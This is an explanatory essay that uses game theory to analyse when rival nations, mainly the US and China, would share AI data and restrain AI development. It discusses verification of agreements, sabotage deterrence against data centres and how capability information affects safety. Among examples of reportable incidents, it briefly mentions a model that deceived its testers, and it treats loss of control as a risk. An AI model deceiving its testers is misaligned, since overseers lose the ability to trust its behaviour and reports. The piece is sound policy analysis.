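# When rival nations will share data and cooperate on AI safety: a game-theoretic analysis

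## What would nations be asked to share, and what can game theory say about it?

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence, and each treats it as a source of economic and military strength. But a model that helps a criminal group make a biological weapon, or one that its developers cannot control, could harm people far from the country that built it. Researchers and officials have therefore proposed that rival governments tell each other more about their AI systems and agree on limits to what they build. Whether a government will do either depends partly on what it expects its rival to do. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies such choices.

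Much of the writing concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. People describe AGI development as a race because the first country to build it might set the technical standards, win the new markets and gain a military edge.

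### Four kinds of data

"Sharing data about AI" can mean several different things, and a government could sensibly agree to one of them and refuse another.

Capability data describe how well a country's AI models perform on tests and how much computing power the country has to train and run them. A rival's military planners would want these figures, and so would anyone trying to negotiate a limit. Not knowing them is also dangerous. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), points out that governments act on what they believe about a rival's AI, so fear of a breakthrough that never happened could provoke an attack. But the figures also show a rival how far behind it is and what is possible. The methods behind a test score can give away more than the score. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical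 Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of testers who found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. Anyone who learns such a technique can use it to get better results from their own models.

Reports of dangers and incidents cover what has gone wrong or nearly has, such as a model that deceived its testers or an AI-assisted attack on a bank. Developers and regulators elsewhere could use them to check their own systems for the same fault. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, as Bucknall and colleagues note, so they miss incidents that never reached the press. Countries would also first have to agree on what counts as an incident. Reporting a weakness is risky for a country because the warning also describes the weakness. A serious study of how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure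 needs detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which few governments would give to a rival.

Safety research develops methods for making AI systems behave as intended and for detecting when they do not. A rival's developers could apply these methods directly, and often everyone would be better off if they did. But making a model safer often makes it more useful too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce the kinds of answers people rate highly, improved both safety and performance. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish the worry that shared research might advance the world's most capable systems from the worry that it might help a lagging country catch up with the leader. A leader might accept the first risk and still refuse to share because of the second.

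Compliance records give inspectors, from the other side or an international body, evidence that a country is keeping to an agreed limit. These records are probably the most sensitive data of all. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that AI developers declare their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), their training and usage data, their training code and how they use their hardware. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so the proposal depends on technology that would let developers prove claims about what they declare without revealing it. Information about who owns computing hardware is less sensitive than information about how the owner uses it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) has the modest aims of locating the hardware, confirming that known hardware is not carrying out a large training run,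 and confirming that test results are authentic. Even an inspector who only counts chips might learn about a data centre's security.

### Norms, commitments and treaties

Governments could agree to share any of this, or to limit what they build, with varying formality. A norm is a shared expectation about how states behave, such as the expectation that a human decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and it needs no signed agreement. A voluntary commitment is an explicit promise without legal force. The American and Chinese presidents made one in November 2024, when they agreed to keep that nuclear decision under human control. Companies make such promises too. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, AI developers promised to publish frameworks for managing the risks of their models.

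The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets the rules for treaties and rests on free consent and good faith. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith.

Signing a treaty is often only the first step, because many treaties bind a state only once it ratifies them, or formally consents to be bound. The Council of Europe (2026), a human-rights organisation, describes its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention had 21 signatories in June 2026. A Council of Europe table shows that the European Union signed in September 2024 and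 ratified in May 2026, but it lists no ratification for Canada or Japan, which signed in February 2025.

Binding agreements are harder to enforce between states than within them. A company that breaks a contract may face a court whose rulings the police can enforce. States have never created an authority with that kind of power over themselves, because each would have to give up control of its own affairs. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto them. Political scientists call this condition anarchy, which *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) defines as "the absence of an authority capable of policing agreements". So an AI agreement between great powers will last only if each government continues to prefer keeping it, given its own interests and what the other is likely to do. This applies to treaties as well as norms,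 although breaking a treaty may do more damage to a government's reputation.

### The race as a table

The game has two players, countries A and B. Each chooses between restraint, which means developing AI with full safety precautions or under an agreed limit, and racing, which means developing it as fast as possible. Neither knows the other's choice when it makes its own. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a country overall. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

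| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 from restraint and 4 from racing. If B races, A gets 0 from restraint and 1 from racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, which makes it A's dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so it races too. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gets 1 from racing, though each would get 3 if both restrained.

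Mutual racing is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. If A switched to restraint while B kept racing, A's payoff would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either country could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by switching to racing.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Flood and Dresher seem to have meant the game as a counterexample to the idea that an equilibrium is the natural solution of a game.

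Only the order of the four payoffs matters for the dilemma, and many situations produce that order. A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that AI does not fit the pattern but gives an example that does. Building nuclear weapons costs a country 1, and a country that builds them alone can take 2 from its rival. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it gets 2 − 1 = 1 and its rival gets −2. If both build, neither can take anything from the other, so each gets −1. From best to worst, the outcomes for a country are racing alone, mutual restraint, mutual racing, and restraint while the other side races, as in the table.

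The game changes if racing alone brings 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a hurried system might go badly wrong and hurt the country that built it along with everyone else. A now does better to restrain if B restrains (3 against 2), but still does better to race if B races (1 against 0), so neither choice is dominant any more. Mutual restraint has become an equilibrium, and mutual racing remains one. This is a coordination game, or more exactly a stag hunt, named after a fable in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

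In the changed game, A's best choice depends on how far it trusts B. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B restraining. On average, restraint is worth 3*q* to A, and racing is worth 2*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Restraint is better when 3*q* > 1 + *q*, which means *q* must be above one half. Other payoffs can easily raise that threshold. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the stag hunt, a shared stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does, so hunting stag is the better choice only if the hunter is more than 75 per cent sure the partner will do the same. In the original table, no degree of trust is enough, because racing is worth 1 + 3*q*, which is always 1 more than restraint.

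### What each side knows

That difference matters for data sharing because a country in a prisoner's dilemma can conclude from its own payoffs alone that it should race, and nothing it learns about its rival's payoffs will change that conclusion. In a coordination game, its decision depends almost entirely on what it believes about its rival.

Suppose that racing alone is actually worth 2 to each country, but each thinks it is worth 4 to the other. Each country's true payoff is private information, known to it but not to its rival. Each expects the other to race, so both race and get 1 each. Both would have shown restraint if they had known each other's true payoffs.

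Talk alone may not keep A and B from racing. If A announced that it, too, was afraid of a reckless race, B would have good reason to doubt it even if A were honest, because a country for which racing alone was worth 4 would make the same announcement. If B believed that country and chose restraint, the country could race and get 4 instead of 1.

Even when both sides have the same true information, they can fail to cooperate if they don't know that the other side has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. If one student says so aloud, the fact becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Two governments could be in the position of the students before anyone speaks.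 A's spies may have discovered that B fears a race, but if A thinks B still believes that A is committed to racing, A will expect B to race and will race too. This is an argument for open declarations and joint statements, even about risks that both sides already understand. Abraham and colleagues likewise conclude that countries will keep accelerating until they have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the global risks.

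### What the models leave out

Models of an AI race simplify drastically. They usually have two players, and they treat each state as one agent with one set of aims, although companies, ministries and armed forces often want different things. The modeller assumes the payoffs, because nobody has measured what winning the race would be worth to China or how bad a catastrophe would be for the United States. The results therefore show only that the players will race if the payoffs fall in a certain order. Claims about order are fairly safe to reason with, but a threshold like the one half above deserves less trust because it depends on the exact sizes of invented numbers.

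Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their basic model further assumes that exactly one country develops AGI, that both countries choose at the same time and have the same payoffs and information, and that speed always adds risk. They also assume that the two governments judge the benefits and dangers alike, which is doubtful for any two governments and especially for these.

A model's results also depend on which options it gives the players. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also begins with the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but in its equilibrium each country sabotages the other. The RAND study by Abraham and colleagues does not include sabotage as an option, so its model could not produce that result.

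### Telling the truth and keeping a promise

The models are still useful for separating problems that look alike. For example, Fearon used them to ask why rational states fight wars when some bargain would leave both sides better off than fighting. He found two convincing explanations. States have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. They may also be unable to commit to a bargain, because one of them would later gain by breaking it.

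Both difficulties carry over to AI. A government may lie about its AI, and it may break a limit that it has accepted. Solving one of these problems does not solve the other. In the original table, two governments with no secrets from each other would still race, since each gains by racing regardless of what it knows. And even if both would gladly keep a limit, they may never agree on one, because neither can be sure the other is honest.

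## Are rival nations in a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game?

Better information about a rival can't end a race if the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, but it might end one if they are in a coordination game. Abraham and colleagues at RAND built a model that can produce either game, depending on four quantities. Much of the dispute about the AI race is about how large those quantities are.

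### The RAND model

Two countries each choose once between restraint and racing, where racing means moving resources from reducing risk to gaining speed. Exactly one will develop AGI. That country gets A, the value of being first, and the other gets B, the value of adopting AGI after its rival has built it. Assume that A is larger than B.

If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the restrained country still comes first with probability x, between 0 and 0.5. If either country races, both suffer a loss c from the extra danger, which could be misuse, great-power war or a system nobody controls.

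Suppose first that the rival restrains. A country that also restrains can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. If it races, it can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting one from the other shows what racing adds:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

The first part is the racing gain, g = (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the difference in value between winning and losing. A nation does better by racing against a restrained rival if g is larger than c.

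If the rival races, racing too is worth 0.5A + 0.5B − c, and restraint is worth xA + (1 − x)B − c. Both include c because the rival has already created the danger, so the difference is g. Since g is always positive, a country that is sure its rival will race does better to race too, however large c is.

If g exceeds c, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c exceeds g, the best choice is to match the rival, which makes it a coordination game.

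For example, let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3. Racing alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent, and winning is worth 8 more than losing, so g = 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. These are a country's payoffs for a small and a larger danger:

| Outcome for the country | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 6 | 6 |
| It races alone | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Both race | 5 | 3 |
| It restrains alone | 3.4 | 1.4 |

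When c = 1, a nation gets a higher payoff by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 6.6 instead of 6 if the rival shows restraint, and 5 instead of 3.4 if the rival races. When c = 3, racing against a restrained rival yields only 4.6 instead of 6, so mutual restraint becomes stable.

A smaller gain from racing, like a bigger danger, can end the dilemma. If the loser received 6 instead of 2, perhaps because the winner had promised to share the benefits, g would fall to 0.8, and c = 1 would be enough. But the loser would have to trust the winner to share the benefits once it had AGI, and nobody could enforce that promise either. The racing gain also shrinks if neglecting safety adds little speed, and is only 0.4 when x = 0.45.

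In the model, c is the same whether one country races or both do, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that dropping this assumption would change the game. Suppose c is 3 when one country races and 5 when both do. Racing against a racing rival now brings 1 and restraint brings 1.4, so restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. This could happen if the loser's system could also cause a disaster, a possibility raised in the comments on the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. But in most models of the race, the first powerful system settles the outcome, so the second racer adds little to c.

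### How much trust restraint needs

Abraham and colleagues go on to study repeated choices, but for a single choice they only compare g with c. Their payoffs also show how far a government would have to trust its rival, although this further step is not in their study. As before, let q be the probability that the government assigns to its rival restraining. If the rival does restrain, restraint leaves the government better off by c − g. If the rival races, restraint leaves it worse off by g. On average, restraint is the better choice when

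q(c − g) > (1 − q)g

which simplifies to q > g/c.

With g = 1.6 and c = 3, the government must think its rival at least 53 per cent likely to show restraint. With c = 16, 10 per cent is enough. With c = 1.7, the game is already a coordination game, but the government would have to be 94 per cent sure, so moving from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game changes very little at first.

This is why trust still matters when the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. A government might be convinced that the harm from the added danger is nearly twice the gain from racing, and still race because it thinks its rival is only 40 per cent likely to hold back. If the rival reasons in the same way, both race and get 3 instead of 6, even though neither has misjudged the danger or wants to cheat.

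Under this formula, different kinds of data also have different uses. Compliance records can raise q because they show what a rival is doing, but they can't help when g exceeds c, since no value of q is then high enough. Reports of dangers can raise a government's estimate of c and so change which game it thinks it is playing. A government that doubts both the danger and its rival probably needs both kinds of evidence.

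*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives an earlier, more general account of when competing AI companies will cooperate by investing enough in safety. It weighs trust against payoffs in the same way and derives five factors that favour cooperation. The table applies these factors to the example with c = 3 and shows how the 53 per cent threshold moves when one payoff changes by one point.

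| Factor | Meaning in the AI race | Trust needed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each side thinks the other likely to restrain | Still 53%, but easier to reach |
| Shared upside | Mutual restraint is worth more (7, not 6) | 40% |
| Low exposure | Restraining alone hurts less (2.4, not 1.4) | 30% |
| Low advantage | Racing alone is worth less (3.6, not 4.6) | 40% |
| Shared downside | Mutual racing is worse (2, not 3) | 30% |

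The sizes of these changes depend on the invented payoffs. Whatever the payoffs, though, a government can restrain itself without trusting its rival only if restraining while the rival races is no worse for it than racing too. Rewards for mutual restraint can't achieve that, however generous they are. So a government that expects the worst of its rival will care most about what happens to it if the rival cheats.

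Askell and colleagues add that the factors affect one another. When one side visibly trusts the other more, the other has reason to trust it more in return, and distrust spreads in the same way. They also expect cooperation to be harder when the two leading competitors are close together, because a small advantage then matters more. Customers, courts and regulators can penalize companies for carelessness, but governments face much less of this pressure, so "low advantage" is harder to arrange between them.

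### The case that there is no dilemma

Several writers argued in 2026 that the AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma. A forum post gives the most explicit model, in which two sides each choose whether to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. If neither builds, both get a payoff of 0. A side that builds alone wins if it keeps control of its system, but with some probability it loses control, which is a disaster for everyone. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first.

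A side will break mutual restraint only if building alone is worth more than 0, so the answer depends on how bad the disaster is compared with how good winning is. If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of disaster passes 10 per cent. If the two are equal in size, the chance has to pass 50 per cent. The post is a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50 per cent. Ash's reason was that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but building an uncontrollable AI is the same act as "firing" it, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with.

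Ash worried about losing, but how bad losing is does not affect whether the post's model is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game, because nobody loses if neither side builds. In the RAND model, somebody always develops AGI, so even if both countries show restraint, each has a 50 per cent chance of coming second. The worse second place is, the larger g becomes. Countries would still fear coming second under an agreement to proceed carefully, but not under an agreement to stop, which is a reason to treat the two separately. A country that agreed to stop would, however, also give up its chance of winning.

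The post concludes that, in game-theoretic terms, an agreement is feasible once the risk passes the threshold. This is true but a little generous. Under the post's own payoffs, when disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good and the risk is exactly 10 per cent, restraint is as good as building only if the rival is certain to hold back. At a risk of 20 per cent, if losing is as bad as winning is good, a government would need to be 44 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. If losing is three times as bad, it would need to be 62 per cent sure. So Ash's worry doesn't make the game a prisoner's dilemma again, but it does make coordination harder. The post itself says that the hard part is verification and assurance.

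In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) dispute the value of winning. They argue that the race has no finish line and that knowledge about AI leaks too quickly for a lead to last. OpenAI said little about its methods when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Developers can also train their models on answers from a rival's model. Anthropic found that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

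In the RAND model, this means B is not far below A, so g is small and even a modest danger outweighs it. Arbel and Tokson add that a military lead would last only if the winner used it to conquer or permanently disable its rival. They think politicians who talk of winning should say openly whether they mean that.

Arbel and Tokson admit that a few producers have kept their leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines for decades, which they attribute to factories, capital and know-how that are hard to copy. The more serious difficulty is AI that improves itself. They expect self-improvement to bring diminishing returns and eventually be limited by hardware and electricity, so a rival would catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. If they are wrong, a lead of a few months could become permanent, and A − B would be enormous.

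Their point about language doesn't depend on any of this. When one government describes AI as a race and invests accordingly, its rival sees a threat and invests too, and each takes the other's spending as proof of hostile intent. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. In the formula, talk of a race lowers q. This could start a race between two countries that would both have preferred restraint, even though their payoffs haven't changed.

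Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that the fact that companies and governments are racing does not show that racing benefits them, because they may have misunderstood what they stand to gain. Chess champions could make the same mistake by playing chess furiously at an event where all the prizes were for checkers. Grace also compares AI developers to cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can get one, when nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. People use the race to justify imposing dangers on others and to dismiss negotiation as hopeless, and both uses assume that going fast is in the racers' interest.

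Boris Babic and Brian Wong, in Fortune (2026), describe the contest between the United States and China as a stag hunt. Their "stag" is partly the gains from trade and partly the prevention of mistakes, such as an escalation that starts because one side overestimates the threat from the other. This kind of cooperation is much easier to picture than a halt to AI development, since neither country has to give up its chance of being first. The two countries could be in a coordination game over preventing accidents and in a prisoner's dilemma over limits on their best models.

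### When governments judge the danger differently

These arguments concern the actual payoffs, but governments act on what they think the payoffs are, as *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about self-interested reasons for a pause, points out. *Why AGI is not like climate change* accepts that a player likely to lose control of its AI has less to gain from racing than it supposes, which would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But it argues that the dilemma lasts as long as both players believe they can race and win. Overfishing visibly empties the sea, whereas the danger from AI may not become obvious in time, so evidence and persuasion have to change the players' minds.

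It is hard to establish what the two governments believe. Arbel and Tokson quote the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He was talking about military AI, but he comes very close to saying that g is larger than c. The forum post mentions a speech in which Xi Jinping referred to the risk of losing control of AI, but notes that an outsider can't easily tell how much this means. Neither remark is good evidence of how a government would act when it had to choose.

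If two countries perceive the risk differently, the less worried one can cause both to race. Suppose g is 1.6 for both countries, but a cautious one puts c at 3 and a confident one puts it at 1. The confident country does better by racing, whatever the cautious one does. If the cautious country knows this, its estimate of q is zero, so it races as well. By its own estimate, its payoff is then 3 instead of 6.

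Askell and colleagues expected the same among companies. A developer that thinks the risk is small sees more to gain from cutting corners, so a cautious developer expects the other not to cooperate and expects to suffer from its carelessness. So a government whose own scientists have convinced it of the danger may keep racing until its rival is convinced too. It therefore has reason to share what it knows about the danger, even with a country it distrusts.

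Countries can also agree about the danger and still want different things because one of them is ahead. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), each country has its own risk threshold, above which pausing is its best response, and the thresholds depend on the capability gap between the two. When the thresholds differ, a pause can suit one country while a race suits the other, which the paper calls "Subversion". The forum post makes a similar point: if the chance of disaster is low enough, a country that expects to win may prefer that both race rather than both pause. This is worse for cooperation than a prisoner's dilemma because that country has no reason to want an agreement.

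Tan (2025) takes a much gloomier view of shared danger in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which models two rivals deciding whether to deploy an AGI that may not be safe. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 10 to whoever deploys it and nothing to the other side, and deployment costs 2. Suppose also that there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster in which each side loses 50. The leader's expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 − 2 = −4. The follower's is −0.2 × 50 = −10, because it faces the same risk of disaster but gains nothing if the AGI is safe. Each side would therefore rather lead, even though the leader's expected payoff is negative.

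A worse disaster doesn't remove the incentive to race. If the disaster means a loss of 100, the leader can expect −14 and the follower −20. Leading is still better by 6, because the expected loss from the disaster is the same for both. Tan calls the range of cases in which rivals deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and shows that it grows as the disaster gets worse. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a related result for companies, which race in a large enough market even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

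Tan's result is consistent with the RAND model. A large enough c makes restraint stable in that model, but c cancels out there too when the rival is certain to race. Tan's follower faces the disaster only because somebody else has gone ahead, and Tan explicitly treats the opponent's acceleration as given, which in effect sets q to zero. The result therefore shows that fear of disaster helps little once trust has gone, but it leaves open whether two governments could have trusted each other earlier. That is a reason to try for an agreement before either side is close to AGI.

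Tan then lets each side believe that its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose a government puts the chance of a disaster at 20 per cent if it deploys and 30 per cent if its rival does. If a disaster means a loss of 50, following is now worth −15, and the advantage of leading rises from 6 to 11. Tan calls the extra 5 the "saviour premium". If the loss is 100, the premium is 10. So the government that most fears a catastrophe may also be in the greatest hurry, because it thinks it is protecting the world from its rival. Both governments could easily think this, though they can't both be right. General warnings about AI might then make matters worse unless each side also had some evidence about the other's precautions.

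### Sabotage and deterrence

In the models discussed so far, a government that expects its rival to race can only race too. In practice, it might prefer to sabotage the rival's computers. In a model by Root, also at RAND, the United States and China would achieve the most economic growth by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other.

This could happen in the earlier example, where winning is worth 8 more than losing. Suppose that a cyberattack on the rival's data centres would move ten percentage points of the chance of winning from the rival to the attacker, a gain worth 0.8. If carrying out the operation lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.3, attacking is the better choice whatever the rival does. When both countries attack, the odds return to where they started, and each has used up resources on its operation and on repairs.

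A larger c removes the temptation to race but not the temptation to sabotage, because sabotage need not make anyone's AI more dangerous. Fear of war might remove it. In the example, a one in twenty chance of starting a war that lowered the attacker's payoff by 20 would be enough. But Root's further models add "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the situation less stable. Conditions that could support cooperation to stop dangerous systems from spreading appear only when Root includes shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread itself.

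*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that makes a bid for AI dominance must expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished. They might start by spying and then have insiders or hackers quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, they could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. The paper argues that this is already the default because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and could push the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars.

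In the example with c = 1, racing against a restrained rival gained a country 0.6. Suppose successful sabotage puts the two countries back on equal terms, removes the added danger and destroys equipment worth 2 to the racer. Racing is no longer worthwhile once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds about 23 per cent. So deterrence might work even if most attacks would fail, provided the rival notices the project in time.

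Deterrence doesn't remove the need to share data, because rivals must be able to tell a bid for dominance from a data centre that runs ordinary chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues also want both sides to make their readiness to attack common knowledge and to agree on what each step of escalation means, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They propose that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI inspectors that report only whether a site is following the rules. A state with nothing to hide would have a strong reason to accept, since openness might save its data centres from sabotage.

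An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, rejects the comparison between AGI and nuclear deterrence. Nuclear weapons produced a stalemate because neither side could win by firing first. The article argues that "mutually assured destruction is no longer a deterrent" because the first country with AGI might win everything. Each country therefore has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before its rival does.

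The objection is a persuasive reply to the hope that fear of catastrophe will restrain both sides, as long as each expects the other to race. But it may not defeat MAIM, which relies on stopping a project before anyone can deploy it. If sabotage works in time, the first mover never gains the advantage of deploying first. The objection still identifies a danger in MAIM, because a government that expects sabotage has a strong incentive to work faster and in secret so that it finishes before its rival can react.

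Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more sympathetic to the same proposal but still find it unstable over time. They think deterrence could prevent a race and slow the most advanced projects for a while, but that it would not stop AI progress permanently and risks military escalation. If developers learned to protect their systems from hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of a missile attack would remain, and a government would have to decide whether stopping an AI project was worth a war with a nuclear power. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Resilience lowers what Askell and colleagues call exposure, because a country that could withstand a rival's breakthrough would have less to lose by holding back and less reason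 to attack first.

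## Does it help when rivals know each other's capabilities?

The RAND model assumes that the two countries are equally capable and that both know this. In reality one country is usually ahead, and neither knows by how much. Knowing would sometimes lead governments to behave more sensibly, but two rivals that discover they are about equally capable may become more reckless than they were before.

### A race between unequal rivals

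*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the best performance wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster that hurts everyone equally.

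A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, apply this model to two states. They write that enmity might be high because the states are already hostile, or because the technology may be so powerful that losing even to a friendlier country would be dangerous. The United States took risks to get the atomic bomb before Germany that it presumably would not have taken to beat Britain. Arbel and Tokson's argument that no lead in AI lasts long implies, in these terms, that enmity should be low.

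Emery-Xu and colleagues also add luck. In the earlier model the best performer always wins, but research is unpredictable and a weaker team sometimes gets there first. They use a logistic contest function, in which a state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

where e is the mathematical constant (about 2.72), the lead is the state's performance minus its rival's, and m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. As m grows, a small lead becomes more valuable, until the slightest one guarantees victory. Armstrong and colleagues' model is this last case.

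### Secrecy and openness compared

The fully decisive race is the easiest to calculate. Suppose each state's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.44, and enmity is 0.9.

In the first case, neither state knows any capability, even its own, and each has an even chance of being the stronger one. If a state lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by 1.44, and winning is worth more than losing by 0.9 times the safety level. But half the time the state would have won anyway, and its AI is now less safe. The two effects balance at a safety level of 0.8. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. It describes governments and companies today much less accurately.

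When each state knows its own capability but not its rival's, its best safety level is its capability divided by 1.9, which is 1 plus the enmity between them. A strong state expects to win, so it can be careful. A weak state wins only if its rival is weak too, and in that case cutting precautions may be enough to win, so it takes the risk.

If both capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap between them. Suppose the gap is 0.18 and the laggard's enmity is 0.9. If the leader wins with a safety level of s, the laggard gets (1 − 0.9)s = 0.1s. If the laggard wins, it gets its own safety level, so it is willing to cut its precautions to as low as 0.1s to win. That would improve its performance by 0.9s relative to the leader's. The leader can stay in front only if 0.9s is no larger than the gap, so it chooses a safety level of 0.18 / 0.9 = 0.2. In general, the leader's safety level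 is the gap divided by enmity, capped at 1. With a gap of 0.9, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

The table shows the winner's safety level for three pairs of states.

| Capabilities | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 1.2 and 1.02 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 and 0.22 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.2 |

When rivals know each other's capabilities, the state with a capability of 1.2 is perfectly safe against a rival whose capability is far from its own and extremely dangerous against one whose capability is close. These effects almost cancel out across all possible pairs. The chance of disaster is about 49.5 per cent whether states know only their own capability or also their rival's, compared with 20 per cent if they know neither.

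The effects don't always cancel. If capabilities can be anywhere between 0 and 3, the chance of disaster is about 13 per cent when each state knows only its own capability and 27 per cent when both are public. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". When capabilities are secret, a disaster is likely only if both states are weak, because a strong state would win and would be careful. When they are public, a disaster is likely if the two states' capabilities are close, which happens more often.

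They also find that extra competitors usually increase the risk of disaster. In the original example, when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, the chance of disaster rises from 20 per cent with two teams to 68 per cent with five. A race between the United States and China could therefore be more dangerous than the two-player models imply if it is really a race between several companies in each country.

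### How much a small lead is worth

Most real races involve some luck, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is safer when luck plays a larger part. In their simulations with the same capability range and enmity as above, the risk of disaster is lower under public information when m is below about 6, and lower under private information when m is above that.

The next table illustrates these values of m. The last column covers two states of equal capability that both know they are equal. Given the model's payoffs, each chooses a safety level of 2 / (m × enmity), again capped at 1.

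| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Safety level of two equal states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 |

When m is 2, even two evenly matched states take every precaution, because cutting corners would gain them so little. Secrecy still does harm. A weak state that can't see its rival's capabilities may cut corners to try to catch up, and it sometimes wins by luck. If it could see that it was far behind, it would know that cutting corners was nearly pointless.

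A value of six already describes a fairly decisive race, in which a state that dropped every precaution would beat an equally capable, fully cautious rival more than 99 per cent of the time. Openness is therefore safer across a wide range of races, although the exact crossing point depends on the assumed range and enmity, and nobody has measured m for AI.

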